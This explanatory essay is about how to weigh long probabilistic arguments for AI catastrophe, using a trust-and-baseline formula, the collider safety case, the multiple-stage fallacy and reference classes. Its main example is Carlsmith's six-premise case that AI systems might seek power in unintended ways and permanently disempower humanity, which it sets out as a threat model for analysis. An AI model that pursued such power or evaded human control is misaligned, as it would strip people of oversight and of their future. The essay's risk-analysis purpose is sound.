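# Choosing the baseline when long arguments about AI risk are discounted

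## Long arguments about AI risk and why people discount them

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nobody has observed such an event, so the case for expecting one rests on arguments, usually with many steps. A typical argument is that companies will build very capable systems, some of those systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people will fail to stop them in time. This is a chain argument, meaning that its conclusion requires each of several uncertain steps to be true. Proponents of AI risk, who regard such a catastrophe this century as a serious possibility, find some chain arguments persuasive. Skeptics, who think it very unlikely, often distrust chain arguments in general. They discount such an argument by giving its conclusion less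 credence than the argument would support if it were sound, because it may contain a flaw they have not found.

Suppose a reader has gone twice through an argument that ends in a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and cannot say which step is wrong. She still does not believe it, because she thinks clever people can make a plausible case for almost anything. Her distrust may be perfectly sensible, but it gives her no basis for choosing between other figures, such as 1% and one in a million.

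The blogger Scott Alexander named and defended this reaction in his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read pseudohistory and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep his prior, the credence he had in the claim before he encountered the argument.

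Alexander, however, was able to adopt the views of archaeology professors. Readers of an argument about AI have no such settled profession to defer to, because forecasters who have studied the question still disagree widely. Alexander also noticed that what seems weird depends on upbringing, and that in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work. So someone who habitually rejects weird conclusions keeps whatever they already believed, whether or not it is true.

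### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument comes from Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He put a probability on every step, which makes the argument unusually easy to inspect. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and execute plans, and their models of the world represent reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

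All six premises are about what happens by 2070. Each probability is conditional, so the 40% in the third row is Carlsmith's credence in that premise if the first two are true. The last column is calculated from these probabilities.

| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
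| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

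Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take.

Carlsmith was most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected a fully safe system to be very difficult to build, but thought it might not be so hard to build one that is safe in the conditions it will actually meet. Developers could, for example, select strongly against any power-seeking they observe in training. But he also thought competition and overconfidence would tempt some of them to deploy systems of doubtful safety. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than all of humanity losing control. A world that had suffered the first might act in time to prevent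 the second, though he was far from certain that it would.

He treated the 5% as unstable. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The 5% is also a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming cannot explain all of that increase, because setting the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only about 8%. He must also have raised his estimate for at least one later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't require all six.

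Carlsmith has not become less worried since. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic, the AI developer he was about to join, would destroy humanity's future. That figure has no end date, so it is not comparable with the one for 2070.

### Reasons for distrust

One way to resist the argument is to challenge a step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the third and fourth premises, which rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He grants that power is useful but denies that much follows from this. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, the argument must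 show that AI systems would pursue power so far, and with so little concern for the consequences, that humanity permanently loses control, and Thorstad finds no good argument for a claim that strong.

A reader whom Thorstad convinces can lower the third and fourth numbers and multiply again, so she doesn't need to discount the argument. Discounting is for readers who have found no such fault but have reasons to distrust the argument because of how it was produced and how it reached them.

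One reason people discount long arguments is selection. People invent and polish arguments for conclusions that interest them, and they share the gripping ones. Readers also select themselves. In a made-up example, a thousand people start on a six-step argument, and a fifth of those remaining lose patience at each step, so about 260 reach the end. These believers can truthfully report that everyone who followed the argument to the end accepts it, and that four in five of the people who considered whichever step a given skeptic rejected thought it was fine. They could report the same about a bad argument. Carlsmith acknowledges that this kind of selection affects him, because the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, who are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it.

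Social pressures within a community can also affect how its members judge AI risk. Garfinkel (2018) described some of these pressures in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. He observed that AI is fun to talk about and that interest in it had become part of the movement's culture. Outsiders did not offer much correction. Skeptical AI researchers rarely explained point by point where the writing went wrong, and people who were not experts kept quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. Claims about the long-run future also can't be checked against results for a long time. Garfinkel suggested watching for "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while the reasons it gives keep changing, as a possible sign of motivated reasoning.

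How much of this still applies is debatable. In 2018 the published case for catastrophe by accident consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and in a typical scenario a single system made a sudden leap in ability. Carlsmith's later version puts much less weight on sudden leaps, and Thorstad's paper is the sort of detailed criticism that Garfinkel found missing. Carlsmith concedes that there has been some drift in the arguments, but he maintains that the central thought (powerful agents with problematic objectives might have reason to disempower people) has stayed much the same. Garfinkel did not regard his own concerns as decisive, and he was fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field to work in.

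The complaint about imprecise concepts bears most directly on length. Garfinkel objected to the reliance on abstractions such as "optimization power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy examples such as the machine that turns the world's resources into paperclips. A vague word does more harm in a long argument than in a short one, because its meaning can change between steps without anyone noticing. Thorstad discusses the word "misaligned", which means roughly "having goals that people would not want it to have". A system that cares slightly too much about whether humans drink green tea is misaligned in this sense, and it would be no surprise if developers built many systems with faults of that size. But the step to catastrophe requires systems whose goals are so far off that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve them. A reader who agrees to the mild sense early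 on can end up committed to the drastic one, even though every sentence she read was true. If each of six steps independently had a 10% chance of hiding such a shift, the chance that none of them did would be about 53% (these figures are again invented).

Carlsmith is more careful than this example might suggest, since his third premise is about unintended power-seeking, not undesirable goals in general. Still, he admits that his premises are too loose for real forecasting.

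Some people also distrust arguments that take the form of a story. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post with a clarification from January 2026, warns about "narrative arguments", which use a story or parable to present a chain of events as probable or even inevitable. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own picture, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He has a background sense that visions of the future of this type generally turn out wrong.

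He says, however, that he tried to allow for that, and for the people around him being a selected group, when he chose his probabilities. He describes doing this "hazily", so nobody can tell how large the allowance was. A reader who lowers the 5% for the same reasons may be counting them twice.

### Long arguments for safety

These reasons for distrust also apply to long arguments that things will go well. One such argument is that testing will expose dangerous tendencies before release, developers will act on what they find, their competitors will do the same, governments will catch those who don't, and the methods will keep working as the systems become more capable. If each step has a 90% probability given the ones before it (an invented figure), the probability that all five hold is 59%. The other 41% includes outcomes in which the world avoids catastrophe some other way, so it is not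 the probability of catastrophe. Likewise, catastrophe could happen in a way that Carlsmith left out.

The way an argument is written partly determines whether catastrophe or safety appears to require a long list of conditions. Carlsmith's appendix restates his six premises as six ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which is enough, and puts the probability of avoiding this particular catastrophe at about 95%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks what it takes to avoid catastrophe, when he could have asked what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second question would make safety the outcome with a list of requirements. Lifland suspects that the first leads Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to estimates of the risk that are too low.

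Social pressures can also favor either conclusion. Carlsmith, discussing the shares he stood to receive from Anthropic, noted that employees who hold equity lose money when a company chooses safety over commercial success, and that this can bias their judgement. The forum post's standard of evidence, results that withstand wide scrutiny and replication, excludes a confident story about a safe transition to superhuman AI just as it excludes one about a disastrous transition. A reader who distrusts long arguments on principle has to distrust both stories, so she cannot assume that AI will probably be fine just because she has rejected the argument for catastrophe.

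### Why distrust leaves a number missing

People reject arguments they cannot fault, and they are often right to. Zeno of Elea's paradox of the runner is the classic example. A fast runner gives a slow one a head start. To overtake, he must first reach the point where the slow runner began, but by then the slow runner has moved on a little. He must then reach that new point, and so on without end, so it seems that he can never get past. Anyone who has watched a race knows that he can, so the argument must contain a mistake. People could be sure of that long before mathematicians had a theory of infinite sums to explain it. If the fast runner covers 10 metres a second, the slow one covers 1 metre a second, and the head start is 90 metres, the stages last 9, 0.9, 0.09 seconds and so on. These add up to exactly 10 seconds, which is when the fast runner draws level.

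We distrust Zeno's argument because we already know that the faster runner overtakes the slower one. We don't yet know the outcome that Carlsmith's chain of probabilities is about, so a reader who distrusts his argument doesn't know that there will be no catastrophe. She suspects only that the argument is a poor guide to whether there will be one, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

So she also needs her trust, the probability that the argument as a whole is sound, and her baseline, the probability of catastrophe if it is not. Her final credence is an average of the argument's figure and the baseline, weighted by her trust. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose her trust is 50%. With a baseline of 0.1%, Carlsmith's 5% becomes about 2.6%. With a baseline of 20%, it becomes 12.5%, so her distrust leaves her with a higher estimate than if she had fully accepted the argument.

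Skeptics and proponents take their baselines from four main places, and what they find there differs widely:

- **Historical reference classes.** A reference class is the set of past cases that someone counts a new case among in order to predict it, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Counted among new technologies, AI looks unlikely to end humanity. Counted among arrivals of a more capable species, it looks a good deal worse for the less capable one.
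- **Failed predictions of doom.** People have forecast the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. Here the reference class consists of predictions, and the thing under suspicion is the kind of person who makes them.
- **Ignorance priors.** An ignorance prior is meant to express having no relevant information, for example by giving each possibility an equal share. With "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as the possibilities, that means 50%.
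- **Burden of proof.** This is a rule about which side must supply reasons, and about what follows if it does not. Some skeptics place the burden on whoever predicts disaster, while some proponents place it on whoever wants to build the systems.

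## The arithmetic of discounting

The weighted average that combines trust with a baseline comes from work on a different danger, that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what to believe after reading a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They thought it would be naive to adopt that figure, because it holds only if the scientists who wrote the report made no mistake. The scientists could not fix this by adding a paragraph about their own fallibility, because that paragraph might contain a mistake too.

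### The formula

Let a be the probability of catastrophe that the argument gives, t the reader's trust and b her baseline. Either the argument is sound and catastrophe happens, which has probability t × a, or the argument is unsound and catastrophe happens, which has probability (1 − t) × b. These cases cannot both occur and there are no others, so her overall credence p is their sum:

p = t·a + (1 − t)·b

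This follows from the axioms of probability, so two people who disagree about p must disagree about at least one of the three numbers on the right.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the one-in-a-billion report looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that if the report is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The first term, which covers a sound report, is then about one in a billion, and the second, which covers a flawed one, is about one in a million. The reader's credence in catastrophe should be roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

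Ord and colleagues call an argument sound if its theory and model are adequate for the question and its calculations are correct. A theory can be wrong in detail, as Newton's mechanics is, and still be adequate for many purposes. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is unsound is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and badly wrong papers are not always retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

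### The collider case

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as their test case. Some critics feared that this particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had concluded from three arguments that there was no significant risk. First, several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that got stuck in planets and stars. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

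Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a tolerable one. If society would accept, say, 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as this one contains a serious error, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues said that we have very little idea what that chance is, and that it would be overly bold to put it so low without further argument.

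The safety argument for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, had already turned out to contain a flaw. One influential paper used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks.

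When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in a safety argument returns the reader to her baseline, which may itself be very low, rather than making disaster likely. The LHC has since run without a disaster, but this hardly settles who was right, because it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

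Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not end the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that readers should take the report's one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the risk still rises to about one in ten million.

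In the collider case, distrust raises the estimate because the argument's figure is so low that almost any baseline is higher. If an argument gives a very high probability, distrust usually lowers the estimate, which is why skeptics find discounting useful against arguments for AI catastrophe.

### When the baseline matters

Suppose a chain argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the overall credence for different levels of trust and baselines. All the inputs are invented.

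| Trust | Baseline 0.1% | Baseline 5% | Baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 86.0% |
| 30% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 54.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 50.4% |

At 90% trust, people with very different baselines end up with similar credences. At 30% trust, people with baselines of 0.1% and 5% differ by less than four percentage points, though anyone who starts from 50% is well above both. At 1% trust, the highest credence is about fifty times the lowest, entirely because of the choice of baseline.

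The lower the baseline, the lower trust must be before the baseline contributes more than the argument to the final credence. The two terms of the formula are equal when t = b/(a + b). This threshold is about 36% for a baseline of 50%, about 5% for a baseline of 5%, and only 0.11% for a baseline of 0.1%. So even in the bottom left cell, where trust is 1%, nine tenths of the final credence comes from the argument.

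A low baseline is therefore not enough to produce a low overall credence. The baseline cannot be negative, so p is at least t × a, and trust can be no higher than p/a. If someone's overall credence is 0.1% and the argument gives 90%, his trust in the argument can be at most 0.1/90, or about 0.11%, which is about one chance in 900 that it is sound. His trust can be that high only if his baseline is zero. If his baseline is 0.05%, his trust must be about half as large. He cannot consistently call the argument "probably wrong, but worth taking seriously" and explain his 0.1% by saying that technologies rarely end the world.

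The constraint is looser for an argument with a modest conclusion. Someone whose overall credence in catastrophe is 0.1% can give up to 2% trust to Carlsmith's argument, which puts the chance at 5%. The constraint also applies to people who are confident of catastrophe. Someone who is 95% sure of it can give at most about 5% trust to an argument that the chance is only 0.1%, whatever their baseline.

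### Baseline and prior

The baseline is sometimes the prior people started with, though they often speak as if it always were. In an example from Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an election model puts the incumbent's chance of winning at more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and the reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident than that, because people make programming errors or swap the candidates' names more often than once in a billion times. If such an error has occurred, the model's result is no evidence about the race, so he returns to the 50% he started with.

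Alexander argues that strong evidence moves an estimate away from 50%, and that without this evidence the estimate goes back. He uses a hallucination to answer the objection that a faulty model is as likely to be too low as too high. If a madman reports that an angel has given the incumbent the same odds, nobody accepts the figure on the grounds that the angel might have erred in either direction. Alexander makes an exception for a fair-looking lottery with a billion players. Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion before and after anyone studies the rules, and if someone has rigged the draw, there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else.

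In the collider case, however, the baseline should be higher than the prior. Suppose a physicist thought, before reading any safety report, that the chance of disaster was one in a million. She then reads a safety argument that relies on black holes decaying. If the argument is unsound, there is a greater chance that black holes do not decay, which would make a collider more dangerous.

The baseline can also be lower than the prior. A reader might begin with a 5% credence in AI catastrophe because she has heard that serious people have a strong case for it. If she then reads the case and finds a flaw, she loses part of her reason for the 5%, so a figure below 5% is a better baseline. She may also have several baselines at once, one for each argument she is considering, but only one prior at any given moment.

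An argument with many steps that gives 90% may contain a mistake that, when corrected, lowers the figure to 60%. The original argument is unsound, but the corrected version is still much more informative than a hallucination. The baseline therefore has to average over repairable failures as well as complete ones. A reader who returns to her prior is assuming that any mistake would make the whole argument uninformative.

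### Discounting by weakening the evidence

Another way to discount an argument is to treat it as evidence and weaken it. The likelihood ratio measures how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks she would have an 80% chance of meeting an argument this convincing if catastrophe were coming, and an 8% chance if it were not. The ratio is 10. If her prior is 5%, her odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 19, or 34.5%. The same ratio raises a prior of 0.1% to 1.0% and a prior of 50% to 90.9%.

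On this approach, distrust moves the ratio towards 1, and Alexander's learned helplessness sets it at exactly 1. Selection also limits the ratio. If clever people would have had a 10% chance of producing an equally gripping argument in a world where AI was safe, the ratio can be at most 10. More effort spent inventing and polishing such arguments raises that chance and so lowers the maximum.

The two methods can give very different results. In the table, 30% trust took the person who started at 0.1% to 27.1%. If the baseline equals the prior, moving that far by multiplying odds requires a likelihood ratio of about 370. The same 30% trust corresponds to a ratio of about 8 for the person who started at 5%, and less than 2 for the one who started at 50%. The same level of trust is therefore a far bigger concession from someone who finds the conclusion absurd than from someone who finds it plausible.

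This suggests that readers should choose trust and baseline together. Someone who thinks a conclusion very improbable has a reason to suspect the argument for it, just as seeing a fast runner overtake a slow one is a reason to suspect Zeno's argument that this can't happen. For a reader with a prior of 0.1%, a ratio of 10 amounts to about 1% trust. A proponent can fairly object that this gives the skeptic's prior a great deal of influence. If a low prior both justifies low trust and serves as the baseline, it affects the answer twice, so the skeptic needs good reasons for it.

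The right method depends on the kind of argument. A ratio suits new evidence, such as an experiment, that the reader adds to what she already knows. Applying it doesn't pull her estimate toward any particular figure, and in the example the person who started at 50% ended slightly above the argument's 90%. The weighted average suits an argument like Carlsmith's, which is an attempt to estimate the probability from all the relevant considerations.

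### One route or all of them

A product of conditional probabilities, like Carlsmith's 5%, is the chance that events follow one particular route to catastrophe. To get the total, a reader has to add the chance that events leave that route somewhere and end in catastrophe anyway:

total = product + (1 − product) × (chance of catastrophe if some step fails)

This has the same form as the discounting formula, with "every step happens" in place of "the argument is sound". Anyone who takes the product as the total has set the last quantity, the baseline, to zero. Few people would defend a baseline of zero, but it is easy to adopt one by accident by stopping after the multiplication. Carlsmith did not assume zero. He would have added a percentage point or two for other routes, which implies about a 1–2% chance of catastrophe if at least one of his premises is false.

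The two formulas deal with different kinds of failure, though. One of Carlsmith's premises may be false even though he judged its probability well, and his 5% already allows for that. Discounting accounts for the possibility that he misjudged the probabilities or set up the problem wrongly. Someone who says "six things would have to happen, so I only half believe the 5%" has counted the uncertainty of the six steps twice.

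Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages usually get an answer that is far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and gives three reasons for it, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). First, each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened, and people don't adjust enough when they only imagine this. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing picture of the race, rather than the picture he would have had after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Second, people forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Third, people tend to assign middling probabilities, so anyone can make a conclusion look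 unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

The third error can be large. Suppose the right probability for some outcome is 90% and someone divides the outcome into ten steps. The steps would need to average about 99% to give 90%. A cautious person who won't go above 90% for any step gets at most about 35%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method gives systematically low answers even when people multiply conditional probabilities, as they should. Its author claimed only 75% confidence in this.

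Kaufman had a personal interest, because Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company could freeze him after death and someone could later revive him. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly, and thought it unlikely, for example, that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none that mattered, since he put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body below 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before he built the model what probability would make him sign up, so he was not looking for an excuse to say no.

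Kaufman's broader point was that some chains really are conjunctive, meaning that the outcome requires every step. Businesses estimate how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each stage of a sale, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and that this is a reason to take the results less seriously.

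So naming the fallacy does not settle any particular case. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the useful question is whether the outcome could still happen if a given step failed. Kaufman could not wake up if his brain had not survived, but AI might cause a catastrophe even if some of Carlsmith's premises were false, for example if people deliberately used it to seize power.

Listing many alternative routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate, which the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the mirror image of the fallacy. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is just under 10%. Someone reluctant to go below 5% for any route gets about 40%. These figures are invented, but a preference for middling numbers can favor skeptics when the conclusion needs all of the listed events and proponents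 when it needs only one.

### Doubting without end

If an argument may be flawed, so may the reader's estimate of how far to trust it, and her estimate of that estimate. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that this series of doubts would destroy every belief if people followed it to the end. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that even an expert mathematician does not fully trust a new proof, because he knows he has made mistakes before. The mathematician should reduce his confidence to allow for them. But he may be wrong about how reliable he is, so he should reduce it again, and keep reducing it until there remains "nothing of the original probability".

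Hume did not think anyone actually reasons themselves into this state. He held that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and that after the first doubt or two the mind is under such strain that further doubts hardly affect it. He concluded that belief cannot rest on reasoning alone.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, argue that the mathematics does not support the collapse. Suppose someone adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. If A is the claim that this answer is correct and B is the claim that supports it, the probability of A is the probability that both are true plus the probability that A is true and B is false. Several well-known philosophers who put Hume's argument into mathematical form, including W. V. Quine, kept the first term and left out the second. Without the second term, each new doubt multiplies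 the probability of the belief by a number below one, so the probability generally shrinks to zero. This is the same omission as treating the probability of one route as the total probability.

Some scholars doubt that Hume had this calculation in mind. Peijnenburg and Atkinson report David Owen's objection that if the probability of A fell to zero, the probability that A is false would rise to 100%. Endless doubt would then produce certainty, whereas Hume was arguing for a total suspension of belief. The objection also applies to a reader who keeps discounting an argument for AI catastrophe until her credence is zero. She has become certain that there will be no catastrophe, though her doubts gave her no reason for certainty.

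With the second part restored, belief settles at a definite value. Take a long chain in which each claim supports the next. Let α be the probability of a claim if the one before it is true, and β its probability if the one before it is false. If one claim has probability x, the next has probability αx + β(1 − x). The chain settles where this leaves x unchanged, so x = αx + β(1 − x), which rearranges to

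x = β/(1 − α + β)

In one of Peijnenburg and Atkinson's examples, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. As the doubts accumulate, the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.86 and then to 0.844, but it never goes below 5/6. In another, α is 0.8, β is 0.3 and belief starts at 0.5. Further doubts then raise belief towards 3/5 instead of lowering it.

The next table gives the probability of the final claim when α is 0.9 and the first claim in the chain is certain. The inputs are again invented. Setting β to zero gives plain multiplication.

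| Number of steps | β = 0 | β = 0.1% | β = 5% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 59.1% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 35.1% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 33.8% | 66.7% |
| No end | 0% | 1.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

For an argument with five or six steps, plain multiplication is close enough if β is tiny. If β is 20%, its estimate for the last claim is already 13 percentage points too low after five steps. The chance that all the steps are true doesn't depend on β and is 4.2% in a chain of 30, but the last claim can be true even when many of the earlier ones are false.

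The first claim also matters less as a chain gets longer. Each extra step multiplies its influence by α − β, so with α at 90% and β at 20%, switching the first claim from certainly true to certainly false changes a ten-step conclusion by less than three percentage points. In *Fading Foundations*, Peijnenburg (2017) uses this effect to argue that people can have good reasons for a belief even if the chain of reasons never ends, because distant reasons matter less than nearby ones. Atkinson and Peijnenburg proved that the sum always converges, even if α and β vary from step to step, and that it equals the probability of the conclusion if the product of the α − β values shrinks to zero. If α and β are the same at every step, the product fails to shrink only when α is 100% and β is zero, and the first claim's influence then never fades.

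*Probabilistic Regresses and the Availability Problem for Infinitism* (2014) accepts many of the mathematical lessons but questions whether an infinite chain with a definite probability gives anyone *reasons* for the conclusion. The same caution applies to arguments about AI, since the formula gives the right answer only if someone has good grounds for α and β. People who build a chain argument usually spend their effort on α, the strength of each link when the previous one holds, but in a long chain with α fixed at 90%, raising β from 0.1% to 20% moves the final belief from 1% to 67%.

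## Past technologies and more capable species as baselines

To get a baseline from history, a reader can look for past cases that resemble AI and count how many ended in catastrophe. The result depends on which cases she counts. An insurer faces the same problem when estimating the chance that a 50-year-old man will live to 80. Suppose he smokes, runs marathons, and had two parents who reached 95. The share of people who reach 80 is different for smokers, marathon runners and children of long-lived parents, and probability theory doesn't determine which share to use as his chance.

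John Venn described what philosophers call the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. A man's life expectancy could be estimated from smokers, or from smokers who run marathons and have long-lived parents. Each narrowing makes the class more like him but leaves fewer people to count. The only class that fits him perfectly contains him alone, and because he is still alive, it provides no lifespans to estimate from.

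Many philosophers thought the reference class problem affected only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, unless their theory is so permissive that it gives no guidance. He thought part of the problem disappears if every probability is explicitly conditional. A man's chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and his chance given that he runs marathons can then both be correct. But he conceded that someone who needs a single number to act on still has to choose between them.

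Insurers have an advantage in choosing a baseline because they make thousands of predictions and can check them. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone predicting many cases at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. Very capable AI is a single case, which skeptics usually count among new technologies and proponents often count among new and more capable species.

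### The case for counting AI as a technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known skeptical case for using past technologies as the baseline. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

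The first premise of *AI as Normal Technology* is that powerful technologies spread slowly. Narayanan's slides on it divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had reorganised their buildings and working methods around it, which took decades.

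The second premise is that progress in AI itself has limits. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers had to keep people safe while collecting data in progressively harder conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable knowledge to be slow to acquire for similar reasons. Learning about medicines or economic policy requires experimenting on people, and societies will limit how fast anyone can do that.

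The third premise is that people can keep control of AI by ordinary means, such as auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use and giving them no more access than they need. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the defence against fraudulent emails, which relies on spam filters and browser warnings because nobody can build a word processor that refuses to write such emails. They also doubt that AI will far outperform humans at most tasks that matter, because people will be using AI too.

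The final argument is from precedent. Most knowledge work now happens over the internet, which would have sounded crazy when the internet began, but the change took a few decades and eliminated only some professions. The Industrial Revolution redefined work almost completely. Narayanan expects a similar change, in which most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

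Narayanan and Kapoor do not give a probability of catastrophe, and none of this provides one. Slow adoption makes some catastrophes less likely because people have time to notice problems and fix them. But it mainly affects when the consequences arrive, and a slow process can still cause serious harm, as two centuries of burning coal have shown.

The thesis also covers a shorter period than the baseline needs to cover. It describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. So a reader who uses the thesis to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 also needs a reason to think that the world it describes will last until then, or that whatever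 follows it will be safe.

People nevertheless read the thesis as a claim about probability. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell takes it to mean that AI is "wildly unlikely to fundamentally transform the condition of humanity". Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and say that if it is, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

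The possibility that AI is not a normal technology matters a great deal for a baseline. To use invented figures, a reader might be 90% confident that AI is a normal technology, and put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her baseline would be about 1%, nearly all of it from the case where AI is not a normal technology.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

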